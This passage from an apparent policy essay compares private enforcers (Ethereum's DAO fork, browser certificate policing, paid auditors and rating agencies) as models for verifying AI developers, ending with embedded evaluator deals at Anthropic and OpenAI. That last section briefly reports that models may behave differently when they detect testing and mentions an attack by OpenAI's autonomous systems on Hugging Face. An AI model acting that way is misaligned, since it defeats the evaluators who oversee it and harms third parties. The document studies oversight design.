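That left a hard fork, in which the new rules are incompatible with the old ones and anyone who doesn't adopt them stays on a separate blockchain. Wilcke (2016) explained in *To fork or not to fork* that at block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs into a contract from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens. Wilcke wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make such a decision. An online vote, weighted by each voter's ether holdings,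 would determine whether Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, carried out the fork by default.

The vote was 87.28 percent in favor and 12.72 percent against, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). But Buterin later put the turnout at 4.5 percent, as Finance Magnates reported in *Vitalik Buterin*. If The DAO's 12 million ether was 14 percent of the supply, the whole supply was about 86 million. The votes in favor would represent about 3.4 million ether, slightly less than the attacker had taken.

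The fork went ahead on 20 July. It did not undo any other transactions. By the time Buterin (2016) reported on it in *Hard Fork Completed*, investors had recovered about 4.5 million ether, and roughly 85 percent of miners had switched to the new software.

Most of the others kept the old blockchain running, and it became known as Ethereum Classic. Its record still listed the stolen coins as the attacker's. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on each blockchain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) said that the foundation would put its resources into the new blockchain, which kept the name Ethereum.

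### Was the fork a betrayal?

The DAO's own terms supported opponents of the fork. They stated that "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms" of the investment, and that no other description could add to them. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, used the same reasoning to defend the exploit. According to Fortune (2016), the writer claimed to have studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". Nobody has established that the attacker wrote the letter, but many people in the Ethereum community agreed with it, including some who stood to lose money.

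Their broader objection was that Ethereum had promised its users permanent records and freedom from the judgment of officials and company boards, as *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) describes. Once miners had rewritten balances for a moral or political reason, they might do so again for a worse one.

Opponents also called the fork a bailout. Reijers and colleagues report that Ethereum's core developers had invested heavily in The DAO, so the people who proposed the rescue and wrote the software for it stood to gain from it. Many earlier projects had lost users' money without getting such help.

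Supporters answered that people should have the last word over software, and that a theft of this size justified an exception. Some thought code might eventually govern by itself, but Ethereum was only a year old and needed flexibility. Others hoped to keep regulators away by fixing the problem themselves, which is also why many industries police themselves.

The argument from The DAO's terms is weaker than it looks, because investors had accepted those terms but Ethereum's miners had not. A contract between investors could hardly oblige thousands of other people to keep processing a thief's transactions. Miners were always free to choose which software to run, so the permanence of a blockchain had always depended on most of them wanting to preserve it.

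The complaint about conflicts of interest is harder to answer. The code had a general rule for upgrades but none for recovering stolen money, declaring an emergency or deciding who would be in charge of one. Reijers and colleagues compare this with a dispute in legal philosophy between Hans Kelsen, who wanted a legal order that depended on rules instead of anyone's personal will, and Carl Schmitt, who argued that an emergency always reveals some person with the power to suspend the rules. They reject the politics that led Schmitt to support the Nazis, but they think his criticism fits The DAO. A small group in a private channel took charge because nobody else had the authority or the contacts.

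Ethereum had no outside body to review what its developers and miners did, and the losing side could only leave. By contrast, many constitutions at least say who may declare an emergency, and FINRA must let the SEC review an expulsion before it takes effect.

Leaving for Ethereum Classic did not settle the dispute over hard forks either. That chain soon had technical problems of its own, and some of its users proposed another hard fork. *Farewell to Westphalia* recounts that the purists threatened to respond with an "Ethereum Classic Classic".

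The fork did not make later rescues routine. In an informal poll about three years later on how much ether would have to be at stake to justify another fork, 63 percent of almost 14,600 respondents said such an intervention was never acceptable, according to The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork*. Respondents may feel differently when their own savings disappear. Still, The DAO held about one-seventh of all ether, and victims of smaller thefts have much less chance of persuading a whole network to change its records.

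### The SEC's answer

The hope of keeping regulators away lasted about a year. On 25 July 2017, the SEC found in a published report that The DAO's tokens were securities. In the announcement, the SEC (2017) warned that federal securities law applies to sales of digital assets by "virtual" organizations. Whether a sale involves a security depends on the "economic realities of the transaction", regardless of the terminology or technology used.

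Under that approach, the absence of a company or a manager mattered less than the fact that thousands of people had paid into a common fund hoping to profit from other people's work. An organization's members could not exempt themselves from securities law by agreeing that code was the only authority over them.

The finding came too late to help the victims of the theft, most of whom the fork had already repaid. Registration probably would not have exposed the bug either, because securities regulators mainly require sellers to disclose risks and don't check the order in which a program updates its balances. But registration would have made someone legally responsible for what investors were told, making it harder for Slock.it to assure the public that their money was safe while denying that it ran the fund.

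The DAO could not have avoided the ordinary legal system for long in any case. It planned to pay contractors who made physical products, and they would need national currency for wages and materials. Its founders had set up a Swiss company to deal with the outside world for it. DuPont notes that investors also worried about tax, liability, and whether an organization with no legal form could own anything.

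### Votes that anyone can buy

Many later organizations kept The DAO's basic design of one vote per token, which makes voting power as unequal as wealth. On 17 May 2016, while The DAO was still raising money, its largest investor owned less than 4 percent of the tokens, but the top 100 owned just over 46 percent. The DAO had more than 10,000 investors, so under 1 percent of them controlled nearly half the votes.

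Large holders, known as whales, may want different things from the people who use a service. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, 2025) treats this as a conflict of interest peculiar to DAOs. In an ordinary company, shareholders worry that managers will serve themselves. A DAO may have no managers, but small holders face much the same problem with whales. A whale might vote to raise fees that it never pays, or to sell assets for a quick profit.

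Low turnout gives large token holders more power. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens and no minimum turnout, and the holders of 45,000 tokens vote, the same 4.5 percent turnout as in the vote on Ethereum's fork. Anyone who owns 50,000 tokens can outvote all of them. An attacker therefore needs to buy 5 percent of the tokens to control the DAO, instead of the 50 percent that the rules seem to require.

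In February 2022, a member took over Build Finance DAO, a small fund that supported new blockchain projects, through its own voting system. The member accumulated tokens and proposed that the fund give that member the power to issue more. The first vote failed, but the second succeeded. The member then sold off the fund's holdings, created more than a billion new tokens, and made about 160 ether. The code worked correctly throughout, counting the votes and carrying out the result, which left every other member without any say.

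An attacker may not have to own the tokens, because they can bribe the people who do. A secret ballot discourages bribery because a buyer can't check how a bribed voter voted. On an open blockchain, a smart contract can check the vote and pay the voter automatically, so neither side has to trust the other. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that this kind of bribery and coercion is possible in every voting system where users create their own keys, the secret codes that control their accounts. Checking voters' identities would not solve the problem, because a registered voter could still sell the use of a key. Marketplaces for votes have since appeared.

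Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) also identify vote buying, low turnout and concentrated power as weaknesses. More elaborate voting systems have had problems too. Some systems built by DAOstack, a company that made tools for running these organizations, gave votes based on reputation as well as tokens. People interviewed for *The rise and fall of DAOstack* still described imbalances of power, and the voting was costly and complicated. By 2021 Buterin had published an essay titled *Moving beyond coin voting governance*.

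Token voting has another defect as a way to protect the public, and better turnout wouldn't fix it. Only investors can vote in a DAO, so a person whom the organization harms has no vote unless they also own tokens. FINRA at least has public governors and answers to the SEC.

### Thefts since The DAO

Developers now often hire specialists to audit a smart contract before its release, by reading the code and testing it for known flaws. On the day of The DAO attack, Buterin called for better tools, including formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program has a stated property. In the meantime, he advised developers against putting more than about $10 million into one contract.

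A proof can be conclusive about the property it covers, but someone has to think of that property first and write it down correctly. For The DAO, one useful property would have been that no investor can withdraw more than their recorded share. Build Finance DAO would also have satisfied that property, because its attacker had permission to withdraw the money and the flaw was in the rule about who could give permission.

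Thefts since then have been far larger than any in 2016. In August 2021, hackers took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The company publicly asked exchanges and miners to stop the hackers' transactions. Over the next 15 days, the hackers returned everything, though nothing in the code required them to.

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency businesses and services had lost $8.74 billion to hacks that year by 2 November, compared with $2.51 billion in 2025. The 2026 losses are more than 160 times what the attacker took from The DAO.

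Other counts are much lower. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports third-quarter losses of $1.28 billion from 268 incidents, and a separate estimate of $1.18 billion from 107 incidents. If the first figure was a 56.2 percent increase, second-quarter losses were about $820 million, and the two quarters together total $2.1 billion. The remaining $6.6 billion in the annual figure would have to come from the first quarter and October. Either losses in those months were extraordinarily high or the annual tally includes losses that the quarterly ones leave out.

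These totals can't show whether software has become safer, because they don't account for how much money it was protecting. The methods of attack are more informative. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026), a September summary covering blockchain-based financial services, reports that thieves have moved away from bugs in smart contracts and increasingly steal keys, deceive employees, take over votes, or exploit the systems that check transfers between blockchains. The largest cases it lists are thefts of $290 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift Protocol, both linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

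This may mean that audits have made simple coding errors less common, or that deceiving an employee is now the easiest way to break in. Either way, inspecting the contract's code is not enough. A thief who steals the key that authorizes payments can use the contract as if they were its owner, even if an auditor correctly found nothing wrong with the code. Auditors may also have reasons to look less carefully, depending on who hired them.

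### What software can and cannot enforce

Software is very good at enforcing rules about facts in its own records. A smart contract can check whether a date has passed, whether the right people have signed, how many votes an option received, or how much money an account holds. It does so for every transaction, at little cost, and nobody can bribe or pressure it. For example, an anonymous thief with about $50 million at stake could not get around The DAO's waiting period, and no regulator had to find the thief or obtain a court order.

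In Becker's terms, such a rule works without punishment because it removes the gain. But when someone finds a way around the rule, the software usually can't penalize them. The fork took the stolen ether back from the attacker on the main blockchain, which left the attacker no worse off than before the theft. A contract could require a deposit that users forfeit if they break a rule. This would deter only breaches the code could detect, and The DAO's code treated the theft as a series of valid withdrawals.

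Code can't recognize intent. The thief and the friendly hackers used the same function in the same way, but they differed in what they meant to do with the money. A court could ask them about their plans, read their messages and see whether they gave the money back. A smart contract could at most apply a crude substitute, such as blocking unusually large withdrawals, which would have stopped the rescue as well as the theft.

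Unforeseen cases are a more basic problem. Human rules have gaps too, but a judge or regulator can fill a gap by asking what the rule was for. A program just executes its next instruction. The DAO's developers could have added an emergency procedure, and later developers can learn from their mistake, but developers can write procedures only for the types of emergency they imagine.

Code also depends on people or instruments for information about the outside world. One idea behind DuPont's proposed charity was that a smart contract could hold money for a group of whales and release it for a cleanup if oil spilled nearby. The contract could pay instantly, and no official could block it. But a person or sensor would have to report the spill, and a polluter could gain by bribing the person or tampering with the sensor. Any system that used signed reports from an AI developer's computers to enforce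 safety rules would face the same problem, because a signature shows where a report came from but can't establish that a model is safe.

The practical remedies mostly return some decisions to people. Developers can delay large payments, limit how much one contract holds, and give someone the power to pause it. A pause would have stopped The DAO's attacker within hours, without a private appeal to exchanges or a change to all of Ethereum. But whoever holds that power could also freeze an honest user's money or demand a favor for releasing it. The organization then has to decide who can use the power, how long a pause can last and who hears an appeal, which are much the same questions FINRA and the SEC have argued over for decades.

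## How browser makers police web certificates

The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers of website security certificates their software will accept. Rejection by even one of them can ruin an issuer's certificate business, and no government agency supervises these decisions. This arrangement comes closer to replacing a regulator than FINRA or INPO does.

### What a certificate proves

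When a customer opens a bank's website over a café's wifi, the browser must check that it has reached the bank's computer and not one run by someone else in the café. The bank's computer sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's domain name to a public key, as Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Only the holder of the matching private key can complete the connection, so an impostor can't pose as the bank by copying the certificate.

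A certificate authority signs a website's certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser relies on a root store, a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If a certificate comes from anyone else, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

A certificate authority checks who controls a domain, not whether they are honest, so a swindler can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

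Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, so a bank can't protect itself by choosing a careful authority. An attacker will look for the most careless one. Chrome's list includes authorities belonging to 43 owners (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). If each owner had a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 35 percent.

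### Rules, audits and public logs

Certificate authorities and browser makers negotiate the basic rules in the CA/Browser Forum. The forum first met in May 2005 and adopted its Baseline Requirements in November 2011, according to Sleevi's *Whats Wrong With the Ecosystem*. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every authority on Chrome's list to follow the latest version of these requirements, and adds some of its own.

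An outside auditor must examine each certificate authority at least once a year, with no gaps in coverage. The authority pays for the audit, which may give the auditor a reason to be lenient. Authorities must also publish a report on every failure "regardless of perceived impact". Núñez worries that private enforcers can keep embarrassing discoveries to themselves, and this rule removes that choice.

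Certificate Transparency makes it much harder to hide a wrongly issued certificate. It consists of public logs whose operators can add entries but can't secretly remove them. Each operator regularly publishes a short fingerprint computed from all the entries in its log. Changing an old entry would change the fingerprint, and outsiders who had kept earlier fingerprints would notice.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a log and gets back a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects certificates that lack these timestamps. If someone tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for the bank's domain, Chrome won't accept it unless it is logged, and once it is logged, the bank's security staff can find it.

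The last step is to remove the authority from the root store. Google can also limit which of an authority's certificates Chrome accepts, for example by rejecting only those issued after a certain date.

### What the auditors missed

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued certificates for Google and many other sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not warn the browser makers. Someone used a forged certificate to intercept the Gmail traffic of about 300,000 Iranians, according to *What Happens When a Root CA Gets Compromised*. The attack was discovered because Chrome had a built-in record of which authorities Google used.

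Certificate Transparency came later, partly in response. By 2017 outsiders were using its logs to find certificates that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued improperly. Google and Mozilla investigated and found that Symantec had failed to supervise companies that checked applicants on its behalf.

More recent removals have often followed a long series of smaller failures. Google dropped Entrust in June 2024. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) called the decision "firm" but left open the possibility that Entrust could return if it showed real change. Google (2025) then dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, citing compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. In July 2026 Google's staff told Firmaprofesional that it had broken a rule requiring website certificates to be kept separate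 from other kinds. The company did not ask for an exemption, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), the public database where certificate authorities file incident reports.

The worst recent failure was at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. A private key of the type it used should be a random number 384 binary digits long, but in April 2025 eMudhra created eight keys that were each a number below 256, including one that was the number 4. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight from public certificates on a laptop in less than a second. Anyone who had done this in the previous 18 months could have impersonated any website to software that accepted eMudhra's certificates.

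Two independent audits missed the problem, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). An outside researcher called Wayne found it and proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each of the eight keys.

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) dates Wayne's report to 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026, and Chrome was blocking the keys that evening. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. By contrast, FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine Securities has taken years.

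| Authority | Failure | Who exposed it | Time until browsers acted | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Intruder issued certificates | Chrome's check on Google's own sites | Days | Bankrupt within weeks |
| Symantec, 2017 | Improper certificates, poor supervision | Outsiders reading the logs, then browser makers | More than a year | Sold to DigiCert |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated breaches of the rules | Public incident reports | About four months | Sold to Sectigo |
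| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated breaches of the rules | Public incident reports | Two months | Customers had to find another authority |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | Mixed types of certificate | Google's staff | 82 days | Asked browser makers to remove it |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Guessable keys | Outside researcher | Hours for the weak keys, a month for its other root | Left the business |

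This table is a biased sample that makes audits look poor, because an authority that fixes a problem its auditor found early does not need to be removed. Still, eMudhra's auditors missed a flaw that a laptop could find almost instantly. Helme points out that the certificates passed every structural check, so the only way to discover the weak keys was to try guessing them. Like the auditors of Responsible Care, eMudhra's auditors could have confirmed that the company had a sensible procedure without testing what the procedure produced.

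The logs didn't reveal the weak keys either, but they helped to show what harm the keys had done. They contained no website certificates issued with these keys, so nobody could have used the keys to deceive a browser that enforces logging, as *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains. An audit could hardly have established this.

### Why authorities take the threat seriously

A browser maker loses very little by removing a certificate authority. Most authorities pay the browser maker nothing, and websites that used the rejected one can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere. Google is making it easier to switch by requiring authorities to support automatic issuing and renewal from March 2027. However, visitors may blame the browser when a site won't load. After the eMudhra removal, people reported on Mozilla Bugzilla that two Indian government sites had stopped working in Firefox.

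The evidence is also unusually good. A wrongly issued certificate carries the certificate authority's signature, so the authority can't plausibly deny issuing it without admitting that it lost control of its key. Anyone could check the eight signatures without relying on Wayne's account.

In Becker's terms, the chance of punishment is fairly high and the sanction is the loss of the whole certificate business. But that business made up only 1 percent of eMudhra's revenue, so even exclusion was a small loss to the company. Exclusion also can't deter a company that is ready to leave the business anyway. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, examined more than 1,300 incidents and found several authorities whose business models put selling certificates ahead of following the rules.

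Exclusion protects users even when deterrence fails. Probably nobody at eMudhra decided that a key of 4 was worth the risk. Blocking the keys still protected the browsers' users, which a fine would not have done.

The browser makers also put the burden of proof on the company. After the first block, Google asked for details of how eMudhra handled its other keys. According to Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the answers did not convince Google that the danger was limited to the eight keys, so Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from the company's remaining root after 16 November. It would be a bad rule here to make the accuser prove the danger, as a court normally does, because only eMudhra knew how it had made its keys.

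### Private power without an appeal

Google's policy reserves many decisions to its "sole discretion". A certificate authority that Google removes can complain in public or sue, but there is no equivalent of the SEC to review the decision.

Google used this power on 3 December 2026, when its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave certificate authorities 102 days to stop using a common type of key called P-256. The rule affects about a quarter of current website certificates. It followed US government warnings about an advance in code-breaking, but nobody has published the details, so outsiders can't judge whether the deadline is sensible.

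Google also runs its own certificate authority, which competes with the ones it polices. Google did not favor itself in this case, since its authority, which Hurst founded, accounts for about two-thirds of the affected certificates by Hurst's count. But little besides antitrust law and bad publicity would stop Google from writing a rule that mainly hurt its competitors.

The shared rules restrain browser makers somewhat, because Google has no authority to grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. Google's representatives said this when DigiCert faced a deadline to cancel faulty certificates and some customers feared outages, according to BTW Media. But Google allows itself case-by-case exceptions to several of its additional rules.

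Large authorities are harder to remove. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that the time and disruption used to depend largely on an authority's size. Browsers can now use the logs' timestamps to accept an authority's old certificates while rejecting new ones, which gives customers time to move. This method works better for an authority that has become unreliable than for one whose existing certificates are suspect. It has not yet been tested by the failure of Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, which would be the hardest case.

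*Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* objects that browser makers either trust an authority fully or not at all, which makes smaller breaches hard to punish. The date limits and extra audits in Google's policy ease this problem a little, but Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock each had many failures before Google acted.

The browser makers' policing also covers only browsers. Many other programs, including the tools that developers use to download and update software, don't check the logs or check whether an authority has cancelled a certificate. The eMudhra certificates were valid until April 2040, so an old device that nobody updates could keep accepting forgeries for years.

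### Governments as authorities and as rivals

A public regulator would have its own conflict of interest, because governments run certificate authorities and some governments want to read people's traffic. SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, lists two cases in which government-run authorities failed. India's NIC, a government agency, admitted to wrongly issuing four certificates and blamed an intruder, but Google knew of others. CNNIC, China's official internet registry, let another company issue certificates, and that company forged some for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting CNNIC in 2015.

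India's government ordered an investigation of eMudhra on 21 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026). By then all four browser makers had blocked the weak keys. The ministry in charge also defended the company and complained of "fear mongering" on social media.

The European Union has limited browser makers' freedom to reject certificate authorities. Its 2024 revision of the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification, requires browsers to recognize website certificates from authorities that member states have approved. Mozilla and many security researchers warned that this could force browsers to keep accepting certificates from a dangerous authority. The final text lets a browser maker take precautions when it has substantiated security concerns, but it must notify the public authorities.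 If the national supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's approved status, the supervisor asks the browser maker to lift the restrictions.

Under eIDAS, a browser maker can act first and face review afterwards, which FINRA cannot do when it expels a firm. That order seems better when a delay of a few hours could expose millions of people. The review also leaves the final decision to someone other than Google, although a supervisor might well be reluctant to rule against a certificate authority that its own government had approved.

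### Possible gatekeepers for AI

In AI, cloud companies look like the closest equivalent to browser makers. Developers rent large numbers of computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, any of which could cut off a customer that failed an audit. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

Suppose a cloud company owns 15 percent of a developer worth $500 billion and earns $10 billion a year by renting it computers. If suspending the developer for 90 days reduced its value by 10 percent, the cloud company would lose $7.5 billion on its shares and about $2.5 billion in rent. Google, by contrast, lost almost nothing by removing eMudhra. Losses that large could tempt a cloud company to be too lenient with a developer it has invested in. Google and Microsoft also build AI models themselves, so they could be tempted to treat rivals too harshly. A developer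 with its own data centers would not depend on a host that could suspend it.

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, could refuse to sell to a developer that broke the rules. But it too has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google designs its own chips. Refusing new sales would also take effect slowly, because chips already in data centers would keep running unless their makers had built in a way to restrict them.

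Large customers such as banks and hospitals have less at stake in any one developer, and many could switch to another. They could refuse to buy without a certificate from an approved verifier. But one customer's refusal would hardly matter to a large developer, and a joint boycott might break antitrust law. Customers also have no leverage over a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

All of these gatekeepers would struggle to detect a breach. A researcher with a laptop could prove that eMudhra's keys were weak, but nobody can examine a finished AI model from outside and tell whether its developer ran the required safety tests or protected the model from theft. A cloud company or a bank would have to rely on auditors' reports, which were the weakest part of the certificate system. Frontier developers are also far fewer than certificate authorities, so excluding one would be more like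 removing Let's Encrypt than removing eMudhra.

Governments may be the best-placed customers, since they buy on a large scale and can do without a good product. But a government that refuses to buy from an unsafe developer is already using public power, and it would need staff who could judge whether the developer was safe.

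## Who chooses and pays the verifier

The verifiers a bank or cloud company would rely on may depend on the developer for their income. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the federal FRONTIER Act and similar state schemes would license verifiers, but developers would typically choose and pay them.

### How a standard drifts down

Suppose a developer pays its verifier $5 million a year and the verifier expects to keep the contract for five years. The verifier discovers that the developer skipped an important safety test. If it reports this, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will hire someone else, so reporting it costs the verifier an average of $12.5 million in fees. If it stays quiet and someone later exposes the false report, it loses other business worth $50 million. Staying quiet is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure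 is below 25 percent.

When developers choose their own verifiers, the standard can fall even if nobody lies. Suppose three honest verifiers would fail 30, 20 and 10 percent of the models they examine. Developers learn this and hire the most lenient one. The strictest verifier then has to relax its methods or lay off staff, and passing an audit comes to mean passing the easiest one available. A careful developer might still choose a strict verifier to impress its customers, but only if they can tell strict verifiers from lenient ones.

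### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state pollution board. The board could fine a plant or close it. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that randomly split 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring auditors as before. In the other group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate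 readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down whatever number would pass.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a plant from the median to the 42nd percentile of pollution. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

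The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or re-checks. The auditors were also measuring a physical quantity, which an engineer could check by putting a probe into the same chimney. By contrast, two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical limit to check against and the backing of a public board, unlike the outside auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

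### When bond issuers started paying for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For most of the 20th century they sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them.

Of the two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's was already charging issuers of corporate bonds in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average during this period. The gap closed after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

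Standard & Poor's raised its ratings mainly for riskier bonds and for bonds likely to bring in larger fees. This points to the conflict of interest as the cause, rather than issuers starting to give it better information.

More competition did not fix this. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative about which borrowers would default. Schemes such as Ball's, in which several private bodies would compete to certify AI developers, may have the same problem.

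Ratings of mortgage securities failed on a much larger scale. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees only partly explain the failure, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to securities of this kind, to stop issuers shopping for ratings. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose. Random assignment had therefore failed in Congress before the Gujarat results came out, even though a financial crisis had just occurred.

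### Accountants after Enron

American companies also pay the accountants who audit their financial statements. Until 2002, accounting firms mostly regulated themselves through peer review, in which one firm inspected another's work. A firm that judged a competitor harshly could expect the same treatment in return.

In 2000, Enron, an energy trading company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Within weeks, another large accounting firm, Deloitte, published a peer review that gave Andersen's audit practice a clean opinion.

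Firms that audit public companies used to review one another's work. In 2002 Congress replaced that peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects accounting firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so the accounting firms it inspects can't threaten to take their business elsewhere.

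Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, but it gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate off after five years.

The PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out for years, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, could compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment.

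In 2024, PCAOB inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 39 percent of the audits reviewed. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskiest audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Inspections also deter bad work much less if the verifier knows in advance which files will be checked and can tidy them. KPMG, a large audit firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

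The PCAOB's own position is not secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to close it and move its work to the SEC. The final law did not include this provision, but that summer the PCAOB's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

AI evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and it may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gave the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

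That month Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The contracts that followed differ considerably.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The fullest account of the terms is 春夏冬's Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. It considers the risk of leaks high because evaluators also work with its competitors.

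Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what a narrow study requires and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval and can say whether they think a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

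| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | The two are discussing a trial on METR's own funds | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the evaluator sees | Most of what Anthropic's risk team sees | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
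| What the company can remove | Information in agreed categories, though Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can't publish | Redacted material | Redacted material, and any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| How it ends | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | After six weeks, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |

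OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings, including the parts the public can't see. Transluce can complain to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

Apollo has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. But under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

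Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, so a worried employee might well say nothing. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

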